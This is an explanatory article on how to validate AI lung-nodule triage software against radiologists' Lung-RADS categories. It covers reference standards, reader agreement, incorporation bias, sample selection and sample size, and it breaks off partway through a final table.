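# Validating AI triage tools for lung nodules against Lung-RADS categories

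## Lung-RADS categories and the software that assigns them

Lung-RADS (Lung CT Screening Reporting and Data System) is a scale for reporting lung cancer screening scans. The American College of Radiology (ACR) created it in 2014, and screening programmes in other countries, including Germany and Brazil, have adopted it. Doctors offer these low-dose CT scans, which use less radiation than ordinary chest CT, to people who feel well but are at risk because of their age and smoking. Kondrashova, Klimeš and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization*, cite the American Thoracic Society's criteria: ages 50 to 80, at least 20 pack-years of smoking (such as a pack a day for 20 years), and either still smoking or having quit within the past 15 years. They also name four large trials, one American and three European, whose investigators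 concluded that this screening reduces deaths from lung cancer.

A radiologist gives each scan a Lung-RADS category, which determines when the person comes back or whether they see a specialist instead. Software can now find nodules (small spots in the lung that may be early cancers), measure them and propose a category. Developers and hospitals mostly test it by counting how often its category matches a radiologist's. How useful that count is depends on what the categories are and how the software assigns them.

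### What a category sets in motion

Lung nodules are far more common than lung cancers among people screened. Kondrashova and colleagues examined 946 first-round scans from HANSE, a screening trial in northern Germany, and found at least one nodule in 765 people, including one person with 86. In the Brazilian trial that *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* (dos Santos, Teles and colleagues, 2025) draws on, nine of 790 people screened had lung cancer. The populations differ, but if about four in five people have a nodule and about one in a hundred has cancer, it isn't feasible to biopsy everyone with a nodule.

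Radiologists need a shared rule for which nodules to leave alone and which to watch. The American College of Radiology's *Lung CT Screening Reporting & Data System (Lung-RADS®)* lists the scale's aims as standardising reports and follow-up advice, reducing confusion in reading the scans and making outcomes easier to monitor. Screening programmes can compare recall rates, for example, only if they mean the same thing by "category 3". *Low-dose CT for lung cancer screening*, a position paper from the Italian college of thoracic radiology, also cites evidence that Lung-RADS lowers the false-positive rate.

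The table gives the main limits in Lung-RADS v2022, the current version from the American College of Radiology. Sizes are mean diameters in millimetres (the average of a nodule's long and short axes) and apply at baseline, the first screening scan. A solid nodule is dense enough to hide the lung tissue behind it. A ground-glass nodule is a haze through which the blood vessels still show, and a part-solid nodule is a haze with a dense core.

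| Category | Solid | Part-solid | Ground-glass | What follows | Estimated share of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No nodule, or clearly benign features | Same | Same | Low-dose CT in 12 months | 39% |
| 2 | Under 6 | Under 6 in total | Under 30 | Low-dose CT in 12 months | 45% |
| 3 | 6 to under 8 | 6 or more in total, core under 6 | 30 or more | Low-dose CT in 6 months | 9% |
| 4A | 8 to under 15 | 6 or more in total, core 6 to under 8 | None | Low-dose CT in 3 months | 4% |
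| 4B | 15 or more | Core 8 or more | None | Referral, diagnostic CT, PET/CT or biopsy | 2% |

Lung-RADS categories depend mainly on how much of a nodule is solid tissue. A 29 mm ground-glass nodule leads only to next year's scan, while a 15 mm solid nodule can lead to a biopsy. Once a part-solid nodule reaches 6 mm overall, its category depends almost entirely on the size of its solid core.

A few scans fall outside these rows. About 1% get category 0, which means the radiologist cannot finish the assessment yet because an earlier scan has still to arrive, part of the lung is unreadable or the findings look like an infection. Fewer than 1% get 4X, which is for category 3 or 4 nodules with another worrying feature, such as spikes at the edge. Cysts, nodules in the airways and smooth nodules against the lining of the lung have separate rules, several of which depend more on a radiologist's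 judgement than on measurement.

For audit purposes, the ACR counts categories 3 and 4 as a positive screen and categories 1 and 2 as a negative one. It estimates that about 84 in 100 scans are negative and about 15 are positive. The line between categories 2 and 3 matters most to someone who wants software to sort scans, because most scans fall below it. The ACR warns in its notes that a person with a negative screen may still have lung cancer.

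A scan gets one category, set by its most suspicious nodule, which radiologists call the risk-dominant nodule. It need not be the largest. A scan with a 20 mm ground-glass nodule (category 2) and a 7 mm solid nodule (category 3) is a category 3. A program can therefore miss dozens of tiny nodules without changing the scan's category, but if it misses or mismeasures the risk-dominant nodule, it can get the category wrong even when it assesses dozens of others correctly.

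The version of Lung-RADS used in a study also matters. According to *ACR Lung-RADS v2022* (2024), version 1.1 of 2019 revised the size limits for ground-glass nodules, and v2022, released in November 2022, added guidance on cysts, airway nodules, nodules beside the pleura and probable infections. *Lung-RADS v2022 Update* (2025), a review, reports that the size limits for solid and subsolid nodules did not change between 1.1 and v2022. The HANSE comparison and the Brazilian study both used 1.1, so their results carry over to the current limits for ordinary nodules, but less safely to the cases covered by the new guidance.

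### How a program gets from a scan to a category

Products differ internally but follow much the same steps: they find candidate nodules, outline them, measure them, classify them by type, match them with an earlier scan and apply the Lung-RADS rules. In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old man's first screening scan shows a solid nodule measuring 8.1 mm by 6.7 mm in the right upper lobe, a 14 mm ground-glass nodule in the left lung, and a 4 mm solid nodule.

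The program first marks everything that resembles a nodule, usually with a neural network. The Brazilian study's network processes slices of the scan in three directions and averages the results, which helps because a blood vessel that looks like a round spot in one plane is usually a tube in another. Some false candidates still get through. Kondrashova and colleagues show three that both of their products marked: a patch of pneumonia, a metal foreign body and a bony spur. Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* (2026), a copy of a summary filed with the US regulator, gives figures for a Fujifilm program that detects nodules of 4 mm and above. On 300 screening scans, 100 of them with nodules, the program had a sensitivity of 78.3% and made 0.76 false marks per scan. In the invented case, suppose the program marks all three nodules and also a branching vessel. If the vessel measured 9 mm and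 the radiologist didn't reject it, it would put the scan in 4A by itself.

The program next outlines each candidate slice by slice, a step called segmentation, and every later measurement depends on that outline. Part-solid nodules need two outlines, one around the whole nodule and one around the core. *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules* describes a commercial program, A-view LungScreen, that does this and lets the user redraw an outline that looks wrong. Kondrashova and colleagues found that radiologists' corrections changed the volumes significantly, and they mention neighbouring blood vessels as a common reason for correcting. If the outline of the man's solid nodule took in a stub of vessel, so that its long axis measured 9.5 mm instead of 8.1 mm, the mean diameter would rise from 7.4 mm to 8.1 mm. The nodule would then be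 category 4A instead of 3, and he would come back in three months instead of six.

If the outline is good, the program follows the ACR's method by measuring the nodule's long and short axes to one decimal place and averaging them: (8.1 + 6.7) / 2 = 7.4 mm. It may also compute a volume, here about 200 mm³. The ACR gives limits in both units. For a solid nodule, category 3 runs from 6 to under 8 mm, or from 113 to under 268 mm³, so this nodule is in category 3 by either measure. Other nodules can fall into different categories by diameter and by volume, so the choice between the two needs to be settled before a validation begins.

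Products also measure nodule volume differently. In the HANSE comparison, Aview (Coreline Soft) measures from the centre of one voxel, the small block that is the CT scan's unit of resolution, to the centre of another. ChestCTExplore, a Siemens Healthineers prototype, measures from the outer edges and corrects for voxels that the nodule only partly fills. Half a voxel on every side is a large difference for a nodule 4 mm wide. Among the nodules that both products found, the median volume was 35.6 mm³ with Aview and 58.8 mm³ with ChestCTExplore. Diameters also depend on the method. The ACR allows the axes to be measured in whichever plane shows the nodule's true size, but Fujifilm's program reports them in the axial (horizontal) plane, so it can underestimate the size of a nodule that is tall from top to bottom.

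The program then classifies the nodule's type, and each product does this differently. Aview uses a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. The Siemens prototype works out the type from how its outlines of the whole nodule and the solid core overlap. ClariPulmo, a Korean product, sorts nodules by the spread of CT densities inside the outline, as Kim, Ahn and Kim (2025) describe in *Impact of Deep Learning 3D CT Super-Resolution on AI-Based Pulmonary Nodule Characterization*. The type affects both the category and the follow-up. A 12 mm nodule is a 2 if it is ground-glass, a 3 if it is part-solid with a 5 mm core, a 4A if it is solid, and a 4B if it is part-solid with a 9 mm core, and follow-up ranges from a year's wait to a referral. The man's nodule is uniformly dense, so any of the three methods should classify it as solid.

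If there is an earlier scan, the program has to find the same spot on it. Some products support this directly. InferRead Lung CT.AI has functions for comparing a nodule across scans, according to a regulatory summary that Innolitics reproduces, and AVIEW LCS, Coreline's screening product, reports a volume doubling time, the time a nodule takes to double in volume at its current rate. The match can affect the category more than the measurement does, because the same nodule can be categorized differently depending on the earlier scan. At 7.4 mm on a first scan, the man's nodule is a 3. If a scan a year earlier had shown nothing at that spot, the nodule would be new, and a new solid nodule of 6 to under 8 mm is a 4A. If he had been called back after a category 3 scan six months ago, when the nodule measured 7.2 mm, it would count as stable and drop to a 2. If his earlier scan were in another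 hospital's archive, his category could be 0 for the moment. Growth has a separate rule (an increase of more than 1.5 mm in mean diameter within 12 months). A change of software between two scans can imitate or conceal growth, so the Italian position paper recommends keeping to one product and one release over time.

Applying the rules is easy, since the program only has to look up each nodule's type, size and history in the ACR's table. The man's 7.4 mm solid nodule is category 3, and the 14 mm ground-glass nodule and the 4 mm speck are each category 2. The program then takes the highest category, as Kondrashova and colleagues did for every participant in HANSE, and proposes category 3 for the scan, which is a positive screen and calls for another low-dose CT in six months. Some programs do not cover the whole scale. ClariPulmo sorts nodules into 2, 3, 4A and 4B, and leaves 0 and 4X to the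 radiologist.

Because of that lookup, a large error in an earlier step can leave the category unchanged while a smaller one changes it. If the program had measured the man's nodule at 6.3 mm, more than a millimetre too small, the category would still be 3, and comparing categories would not reveal the error. Measuring the nodule 0.6 mm too large would put it in 4A.

### Which of these programs is triage software

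"AI for lung nodules" covers at least four types of program, and their functions differ enough that validating one provides little evidence about another.

Detection software draws a radiologist's attention to places on the image. Fujifilm's program, for example, puts a box around each nodule and provides an outline and measurements for the radiologist to use while reading the scan. Its stated purpose excludes telling benign nodules from malignant ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for the American market in a letter of May 2026. The program in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a study of 650 scans at the Boston-area hospital group Mass General Brigham, is also detection software, and reports the number, location and size of nodules. It does not assign a category, although its measurements and the ACR's table would be enough to partly work one out.

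Software that assigns a Lung-RADS category goes through the whole sequence above. AVIEW LCS lists a category among its outputs, which Innolitics quotes as a classification "proposed to aid with findings". ClariPulmo and the Brazilian study's platform also produce one. The obvious test for these programs is whether their categories agree with a radiologist's.

Lung-RADS is a much less obvious reference standard for software that scores cancer risk. According to Innolitics' *RevealAI-Lung* (2026), the software of that name compares a nodule that someone has already identified with a database of known nodules and returns a similarity score to help a clinician judge the risk of cancer. It is intended for nodules found by chance, outside screening. Median Technologies' eyonis LCS, a screening product that the FDA (2026) cleared in February, finds nodules itself and scores each from 1 to 10. Median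 tested it against biopsy results or at least 12 months without change, and left pure ground-glass nodules out of its scope. A cancer-risk score can disagree with Lung-RADS and be right. An 8 mm nodule that the software rates as almost certainly harmless is still a 4A under the ACR's limits, so counting the mismatch as an error would penalise the software for estimating cancer risk rather than the category.

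American regulators use "triage" for worklist software that changes the order in which people read scans. Section 892.2080 of the federal medical device regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, covers software that alerts named clinicians that a time-sensitive image is waiting. The software does not mark locations on the image or remove cases from the reading queue, and every patient still receives normal care. FDA's *Product Classification* adds that such a device provides no information from its image analysis beyond the triage and notification. A program that displayed a Lung-RADS category or drew a box around a nodule would exceed that definition.

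The typical product in this class is designed for emergencies. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, reports on a program for abdominal and pelvic scans whose findings include a collapsed lung and a perforated bowel, where an hour's delay can do harm. Lung screening is less urgent, since even a 4A nodule waits three months for its next scan. Products in this class can still be used in cancer screening, and Innolitics lists one under the same regulation that flags mammograms with suspicious findings. But a lung programme would benefit mainly by saving radiologists' time, and they spend most of that time on the 84 scans in 100 that turn out negative.

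Radiologists and researchers use "triage" more loosely, for any sorting of scans, including setting some aside as negative. In this wider sense, a program that detects nodules or assigns categories becomes a triage tool when someone uses its output to decide which scans to read first or skip. Most of the published evidence on lung screening concerns programs of this sort. In HANSE, Aview assisted a radiologist who had already read the scan once, and Kondrashova and colleagues state that it should not replace a human reader. The Brazilian platform finds nodules and assigns categories. After comparing it with two radiologists, dos Santos and colleagues proposed using it for triage, with the scans it classifies as negative going to the end of the queue.

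Under the proposal, a radiologist eventually reads every scan, so if the software wrongly calls a scan negative, a cancer in it is found late. If scans the software calls negative were left unread, the same mistake would mean a missed cancer, at least until the next yearly scan. The software, the category it assigns and its agreement with radiologists would be the same in both cases.

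## Choosing the reading that the software is checked against

If a program matches a hospital's radiologists on 75% of scans, the other 25% may be the program's errors, the radiologists' errors, or scans on which any two competent readers would differ. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Whoever runs a validation therefore has to decide, before looking at any output, whose reading will serve as the reference, the one treated as correct. A later cancer diagnosis can't replace the reference reading, because a nodule that turns out to be benign may still have been correctly categorized as 4A.

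### Five possible references

The easiest reference to obtain is the report that a radiologist has already written for the patient. A hospital has one for every scan, and the reports record the advice that patients received. But radiologists don't write them for validation, so they may lack a Lung-RADS category or the details needed to assign one. In *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals*, Kim, You and colleagues (2026) describe 60 outside screening scans that radiologists at a South Korean tertiary hospital (a large referral centre) had reread without giving Lung-RADS categories. One thoracic radiologist had to work out the categories from the reports. Thirty-nine reports gave the nodule's type and size, and four suggested an infection. Eleven gave no size, so the radiologist measured the nodule, and six described no nodule, so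 the radiologist checked the images. For those 17 scans, the reference was partly a fresh reading by one person.

A single expert who rereads every scan avoids such gaps and applies the rules the same way throughout, but the reference then reflects that person's habits. *Variability in interpretation of low-dose chest CT using computerized assessment* (Hwang, Goo and colleagues, 2021) compared two readings of 3,353 first-round scans from South Korea's national screening programme. Twenty radiologists at 14 institutions read the scans during routine screening, and an expert central radiologist later reread them all with the same software. The local radiologists put 20.0% of scans in category 3 or 4, and the central radiologist put 27.3% there, a difference of about 245 people. The central radiologist recorded every non-calcified nodule of 3 mm or more and did not reject the software's outlines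 at will. This made the reading more uniform, and the coefficient of variation of the positive rate between institutions (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.30 to 0.12. It also tied the reading closely to the software's output, so using it as the reference would favour that same software in a test.

Two or more radiologists can also read the scans separately and then resolve any disagreements. In the Brazilian study, dos Santos and colleagues had two thoracic radiologists, one with 14 years' experience of chest images and one with two, classify every scan without seeing the software's results, and took their consensus as final. Consensus removes slips, such as a nodule that one reader scrolled past. It does less to correct habits the readers share, and if one reader is much more senior, the consensus may just be that reader's opinion. It also erases the disagreements,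 which are worth keeping. Dos Santos and colleagues report the software's agreement with the consensus but not the two radiologists' agreement with each other, so the paper doesn't show how hard the scans were to classify.

Under adjudication, a further expert or a panel decides the category. This may be the only workable reference for category 4X, which can't be assigned from measurements alone. In *Effectiveness of radiologist training in improving reader agreement for Lung-RADS 4X categorization*, 19 radiologists judged which nodules belonged in 4X, and an expert panel supplied the reference. Before training, the radiologists' average kappa against the panel was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They put 56.4% of the nodules in 4X before training and 33.4% after it, so a routine report is an unreliable reference for that category.

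Adjudication distorts the result if the expert sees only the scans on which the software and the radiologist differ, as in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*. Suppose the two match on 80 scans out of 100, and the expert sides with the software on five of the other 20. Agreement rises from 80 scans to 85. The software and the radiologist may both be wrong on some of the original 80, but the expert never reviews those, so adjudication can raise the agreement figure but never lower it. This made little difference in the Boston study, where the expert overturned only two reports, but it is safer to include a random sample of matching scans in the expert's review, without marking which they are.

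The last candidate is a phantom, a model chest that holds artificial nodules of known size. It is the only candidate for which the correct answer is certain, because its maker chose the sizes, and it will show if a program measures nodules 0.6 mm too large. But it tests only measurement, not judgments such as whether a nodule is a scar or which of five is the most suspicious. The reference for the category of a whole scan therefore has to be a person's reading, and its quality depends on how reproducible such readings are.

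### How far radiologists agree with one another

In *Observer variability for Lung-RADS categorisation of lung cancer screening CTs* (2018), van Riel, Jacobs and colleagues gave 160 scans from the US National Lung Screening Trial to three radiologists and four fifth-year residents from five medical centres. The researchers chose 40 scans for each of four groups (categories 1 and 2 together, 3, 4A and 4B), half from the first screening round and half from the second. The readers practised on 24 scans with feedback, kept a printout of the rules beside them and had unlimited time. They picked the risk-dominant nodule, measured it by hand and assigned a category, with the workstation's detection marks and automatic volumes switched off.

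Weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements between distant categories more than those between neighbouring ones, averaged 0.67 over the 21 possible pairs of readers and ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. Agreement was a little better on first-round scans (0.70) than on follow-up scans (0.63), where readers also had to judge growth. Across the 160 scans, the two readers in a pair chose different categories in 971 of 3,360 comparisons (29%). In 278 comparisons (8%), one reader chose category 1 or 2 and the other 4A or 4B, which would have changed the patient's next appointment by at least nine months. The other disagreements would have moved it by six months at most.

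Anyone planning to sort scans into positive and negative will care more about the positive rates. The seven readers put between 44% and 61% of the same 160 scans in category 3 or above. Van Riel and colleagues also report that two readers differed by an average of 12 scans on positive versus negative. This must be the difference between the readers' totals, because on an average of 13 scans per pair, one reader chose category 1 or 2 and the other chose category 4. Two readers therefore disagreed, on average, about more than 12 individual scans.

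Of the 971 disagreements, 721 came from readers choosing different nodules as risk-dominant. Readers usually annotated only the nodule they had chosen, so the investigators couldn't tell whether another reader had missed it or had seen it and thought it less important. A validation study can avoid this by having its reference readers mark every nodule above a set size.

The readers also misapplied the rules in 68 of 1,120 readings (6%), choosing a category that did not follow from their own measurements. Individual readers made between 3 and 19 such errors. Van Riel and colleagues corrected these before computing agreement, so agreement among a hospital's uncorrected reports would probably be below 0.67. If the reference holds only categories, a program that measures a nodule exactly as the radiologist did and applies the table correctly will be marked wrong wherever the radiologist misapplied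 it. If readers also record nodule type and diameters, someone can check whether each category follows from them.

This setting was favourable in some ways, because the readers received training and had no time pressure, but only one of the seven had read screening scans before. They also mostly agreed on the cancers, choosing 4A or 4B in 87 of 91 readings of scans from the 13 people diagnosed with lung cancer that year.

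Agreement can be much lower in ordinary care. Kim, You and colleagues compared three readings of each of 60 scans: the original report from one of 29 local hospitals, the category reconstructed from the tertiary hospital's rereading, and a reading by a thoracic radiologist who saw no clinical information. Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two readers, was 0.44. The local reports had a kappa of 0.30 with the tertiary rereading and 0.28 with the thoracic radiologist, while the tertiary rereading and the thoracic radiologist had a kappa of 0.82 with each other. The local and tertiary categories differed on half of the scans, and on 21 of the 60 the difference changed follow-up by nine months or more.

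The low figures are probably too pessimistic for a screening programme. Patients reached the tertiary hospital largely because a local radiologist had found something suspicious, so the sample is missing most of the easy negatives. Local radiologists had called 50 of the 60 scans positive, against 29 at the tertiary hospital, and the rereading downgraded 26 scans and upgraded four. The 0.82, however, is too high. The thoracic radiologist who gave the independent reading was also one of the three who had reread the scans in routine work, and had read a random share of them at least six months earlier. Some of the agreement is therefore between that radiologist's own two readings, and the rest is between colleagues in one department.

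The causes of disagreement differed too. None of the 30 disagreements came from choosing different nodules, probably because the tertiary radiologists knew the reason for referral. Eleven came from measuring the same nodule differently, and ten from interpreting a finding differently, such as when one reader saw a nodule and the other saw infection or mucus. Six came from category 2b, a Korean addition to the scale for nodules that look like the remains of tuberculosis.

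In a validation, a program that reproduced the tertiary hospital's categories perfectly would have a kappa of 0.82 against the thoracic radiologist and 0.30 against the local reports. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies of Lung-RADS agreement with kappas from 0.34 to 0.99, depending on the readers' experience, how they measured and the type of nodule.

Radiologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. In *Assisted versus Manual Interpretation of Low-Dose CT Scans for Lung Cancer Screening* (Jacobs, Schreuder and colleagues, 2021), seven readers assessed 160 trial scans twice, two weeks apart. The average weighted kappa between a reader's two readings was 0.67, no better than the agreement between different readers in van Riel's study. The readers used a different viewer each time, which accounts for some of the difference, but a single reading by one expert is still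 a weak basis for calling a program wrong.

### What software support does to agreement between readers

If hand measurement and overlooked nodules cause much of the disagreement, giving every reader the same software ought to reduce it. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by comparing a standard hospital viewer with a dedicated screening viewer that detects nodules and measures their volume. Park, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Application of computer-aided diagnosis for Lung-RADS categorization in CT screening*, gave radiologists a program that displayed up to five of the most suspicious nodules with their sizes and a predicted category. Before Lung-RADS existed, Jeon, Goo and colleagues (2012), in *Computer-aided nodule detection and volumetry to reduce variability between radiologists*, let readers revise their first opinion after seeing the software's marks and sizes. All three studies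 used scans from the American trial, and all the kappas in the table are for the whole group of readers.

| Study | Readers | Scans | Kappa without software | Kappa with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 7 | 134 | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.66 to 0.67 |
| Park and colleagues | 5 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 7 | 160 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Agreement improved each time, but by less than one might hope. The 0.58 is also lower than van Riel's 0.67 for similar scans, probably because it doesn't count near misses as partial agreement. Kappas of different types can't be compared directly.

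Agreement between readers improved less in Park's study than the rise in kappa from 0.60 to 0.65 suggests. Five readers and 200 scans give 2,000 pairwise comparisons. Park and colleagues count 371 disagreements without the software and 365 with it, so agreement rose only from just over 81% to just under 82%. Kappa rose mainly because the readers spread the scans over more categories, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. With the software, readers raised a scan's category in 12.3% of cases on average and lowered it in 4.4%. Disagreements over size fell from 5.1% to 3.1% of comparisons, but disagreements over which nodule was risk-dominant rose from 201 to 232, so displaying five candidates evidently does not resolve that choice.

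Park's clearest gain was in the 31 scans with cancer. Out of 310 comparisons between readers, the number in which one chose category 1 or 2 and the other chose 4A or 4B fell from 32 to 16. Jacobs's readers were faster on the dedicated viewer, with a median reading time of 86 seconds, compared with 160 seconds on the standard one.

Radiologists' results can vary widely even with the same software if they are free to use it differently. All 20 local radiologists in the Korean programme had the same system, but their positive rates ranged from 7.5% to 43.3%. Differences between patients could explain some of that range. But when Hwang and colleagues had one person read the same scans, the spread between institutions shrank by more than half, so most of it came from the readers.

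Better agreement among assisted readers is also weaker evidence than it seems. If three radiologists all accept a program's measurement of 8.2 mm, they agree perfectly even if the measurement is wrong. This is a problem when their readings are used to validate that program, because the readings can repeat its errors.

### Incorporation bias

Catalog of Bias, an online guide to errors in medical research, defines incorporation bias as bias that occurs when the results of the test under study form part of the reference. Its example is studies of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer, in which the PSA result was one of the criteria for deciding who had the disease. A lung nodule program can influence its own reference less visibly, if the radiologist sees its results on screen while making the reference reading.

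Suppose a woman's scan shows one solid nodule. The program measures it at 8.3 mm, which makes it category 4A. If the radiologist works without the program, she measures the nodule by hand at 7.6 mm and reports category 3, so the validation records a disagreement.

Now suppose that when the radiologist opens the scan, the program has already outlined the nodule and labeled it "8.3 mm". The outline looks reasonable. To change the figure she would have to redraw the outline, and she knows that a colleague's measurement could easily differ from hers by 0.7 mm, so she accepts the figure and reports 4A. The validation later counts this as a match, but both categories come from the program's measurement.

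Seeing the program's output can raise a radiologist's agreement with it. Suppose a radiologist working alone would match the program on 70 of 100 scans. With the output in view, she keeps her own opinion on 12 of the other 30 and goes along with the program on 18. Agreement rises to 88%, although the program has not improved. The 18 may include nodules she would have missed and was right to add, as well as measurements she should have corrected, and the 88% doesn't distinguish them. If the program misses a nodule, she may relax on seeing no marks and miss it too. The nodule then goes unrecorded, and the scan counts as a match in category 1.

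The bias can also lower agreement, as Catalog of Bias notes. For instance, a radiologist who has dismissed dozens of false marks may dismiss a true one as well. It therefore helps to work out which way the bias probably ran before trusting a result. In the Boston study, 18 radiologists wrote the reports with the software's output available. The investigators expected this to inflate agreement, but agreement was low, and they inferred that many of the radiologists had not relied on the output.

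Using one product to help produce the reference reading also weakens comparisons between products. In HANSE, a second radiologist reviewed the scans in categories 3 and 4 and could see the first reading, which had been made with Aview's help. The result was the reference for both Aview and the Siemens prototype, and Kondrashova and colleagues acknowledge that using the other product might have changed it. A scan that the first radiologist and Aview together wrongly placed in category 2 would not have had a second review. Studies that check some patients more thoroughly than others tend to report better results. Catalog of Bias cites an assessment in which studies with two or more reference standards reported odds ratios (a single figure for how well a test separates the sick from the healthy) 60% higher on average than studies with one.

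### Blinded or assisted

Blinding the reference readers to the software's output removes this bias. Any other reference is hard to defend when the program will set scans aside without a radiologist looking at them, because the validation has to show how the program performs on its own.

The case for assisted reading starts with the nodules that radiologists miss. Dos Santos and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 150 screening scans in which the radiologist found 518 of 628 true nodules and the software found 456. Only the software found the other 110, and in six patients those were the only nodules on the scan, so the follow-up changed. If the radiologist's unaided reading had been the reference, those 110 correct detections would have counted as false marks, in addition to the 478 that really were false.

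Assisted reading may also match daily work better. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, notes that more than ten products on the European market are cleared as aids to radiologists. If a hospital that already reads with one of them tested a new program against unaided readers, it would be comparing the program with a kind of reading it no longer does.

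Finding more nodules is not necessarily better, however. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) reports a randomised trial among people without symptoms who had booked their own health checks. Radiologists with AI assistance reported nodules in 52.9% of people, compared with 32.6% for radiologists without it. The assisted group also received more recommendations for follow-up scans. Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during the reported follow-up, and the trial gives no evidence that finding the extra nodules helped anyone. A reference reading made with AI assistance would treat those nodules as correct findings, which they may well be for the purpose of assigning a Lung-RADS category.

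A validation can get much of the benefit of both blinded and software-aided reading by fixing the order of work. The radiologists first read blind and lock in a category, the nodule's position and its diameters. After seeing the program's marks, they may add a nodule they overlooked, noting that they did so, but they measure it by hand and keep their earlier measurements. The study can then report the program's agreement with the locked reading and with the revised one. The difference between these results measures how much the software contributed to its own reference. Dos Santos and colleagues did part of this. They kept the blinded consensus as the reference, and a radiologist then reviewed the software's analysis of every scan to list the larger nodules it had missed or outlined badly. Using another manufacturer's program as the aid is a simpler compromise. It stops readers from copying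 the measurement under test, though two programs may well miss the same nodules.

The main argument against blind reading is the time it takes. One radiologist would need about 22 hours to read 500 scans on a standard viewer and about 12 on the dedicated one, at the median speeds Jacobs and colleagues measured.

### Reporting the readers' agreement beside the software's

Whichever reference a study uses, it should report the software's agreement with radiologists alongside the radiologists' agreement with one another, measured on the same scans with the same statistic. The software's figure is hard to interpret alone. A kappa of 0.60 is good if radiologists reach 0.62 among themselves and poor if they reach 0.82. Studies should not take the radiologists' figure from another paper, because published values vary widely.

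A study of LI-RADS, the liver counterpart of Lung-RADS, illustrates how much it helps to compare radiologists with the same reference as the software. *Utilizing a domain-specific large language model for LI-RADS v2018 categorization* describes a language model that assigned categories from written MRI reports. Its kappa against an expert consensus was 0.54, while two individual radiologists reached 0.82 and 0.86. The model got 73 of 117 liver findings right, and the radiologists got 101 and 105. Without the radiologists' results, the model's kappa would look respectable, and close to the agreement between unaided readers of lung scans.

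When a radiologist who helped form the consensus is compared with it, they are scored partly against their own reading. This incorporation bias favors the radiologist and makes the software look worse than it should. A fair comparison leaves one reader out each time. With three readers A, B and C, A and the software are scored against the consensus of B and C, then B and the software against A and C, and finally C and the software against A and B. A simpler alternative is to skip the consensus and report kappa for every pair of radiologists and for the software with each radiologist.

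A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant test result is weak evidence that the software is as good as a radiologist. For example, *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion*, on a sign that rectal cancer has spread into veins, reports kappas of 0.713 and 0.736 between a model and two senior radiologists. It found no significant difference between that agreement and the agreement of senior with mid-level radiologists (p = 0.074).

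It is better to set in advance how much extra disagreement would be tolerable. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of children's hip X-rays, shows how to do this for a measurement. Four readers measured the same angle on two kinds of X-ray, in two sessions at least four weeks apart. The investigators then estimated how much variability switching between the two kinds added to the variability within one kind. They had set a margin of 3 degrees beforehand, and would accept the two kinds as interchangeable only if the upper confidence limit of the added variability stayed below it. A lung study could do the same with mean diameter and a margin in millimetres, provided its radiologists measure each nodule twice.

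Confidence intervals should also reflect uncertainty in the reference reading. In its guidance on clinical studies of detection aids, which does not cover triage devices, the FDA recommends intervals that account for variability among readers, among cases and, where appropriate, in the reference itself. Given the 29% disagreement rate between trained readers, an interval that treats the reference as certain will be too narrow.

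A hospital that can afford only one reference reader for 500 scans can still measure reader agreement by having a second radiologist read a random 100 of them blind. For those 100 scans, it can publish the kappa between the two radiologists alongside the software's kappa with each of them.

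## Choosing the scans, the unit of comparison and the rule settings

After choosing the readers, a hospital has to decide which scans they read, whether to score nodules or whole scans, and which version of Lung-RADS the readers and the software apply. These choices can greatly change the measured agreement, so they belong in a dated protocol written before the software runs on the first scan. A team that makes them afterwards can easily pick settings that favor the software without meaning to.

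### Consecutive or enriched scans

A consecutive sample includes every screening scan from a given period. Its mix of Lung-RADS categories matches the programme's, so it shows how many scans the software would flag there and how many of those flags a radiologist would uphold. For an enriched sample, investigators deliberately include extra suspicious scans. This provides enough scans in the rare categories to show how the software handles them, but the mix is artificial.

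Suppose a program flags 90% of the scans that radiologists call positive and 20% of those they call negative. Among 1,000 ordinary scans, 150 of them positive, it flags 135 correctly and 170 wrongly, so 44% of its flags are right. Among 1,000 scans of which 750 are positive, the proportion in the set that van Riel and colleagues used, the same program flags 675 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 93% of its flags are right. Researchers can therefore use a sample enriched with positive scans to estimate the 90% and 20% rates. They can't use it to estimate, for ordinary scans, the share of flags that are right, the workload or the overall percent agreement, and kappa also changes with the proportion of positive scans.

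Even the 90% carries over only if the scans in each category are typical. Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, reviewed 11 studies of commercial products on screening CT and judged all of them to be at high risk of bias. Six used enriched samples, four used consecutive patients and one used a random sample. One of the enriched samples included only people with a solid nodule and no lung cancer diagnosis in the next two years, so its results can't be used to judge the software on scans of people with cancer, which matter most. Geppert and colleagues also mark down studies that use test sets, because radiologists are known to read differently in a laboratory than in the clinic.

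### How many scans

The rarest category that the study has to say something about sets the sample size. Category 4B makes up about 2% of screening scans, so 1,000 consecutive scans hold about 20. If the software misses none of them, the observed miss rate is 0%, but the true rate could be a good deal higher. The upper limit is the miss rate p at which 20 scans without a miss would happen only one time in 20:

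(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 14%.

So even if the software makes no errors on 1,000 scans, it could still be missing one 4B scan in seven. Bringing the upper limit on the miss rate below 5% requires 59 scans in category 4B with no misses, and more if the software misses any.

| Misses | 4B scans needed to show a miss rate under 5% | Consecutive scans that hold about that many |
|---|---|---|
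| 0 | 59 | 2,950 |
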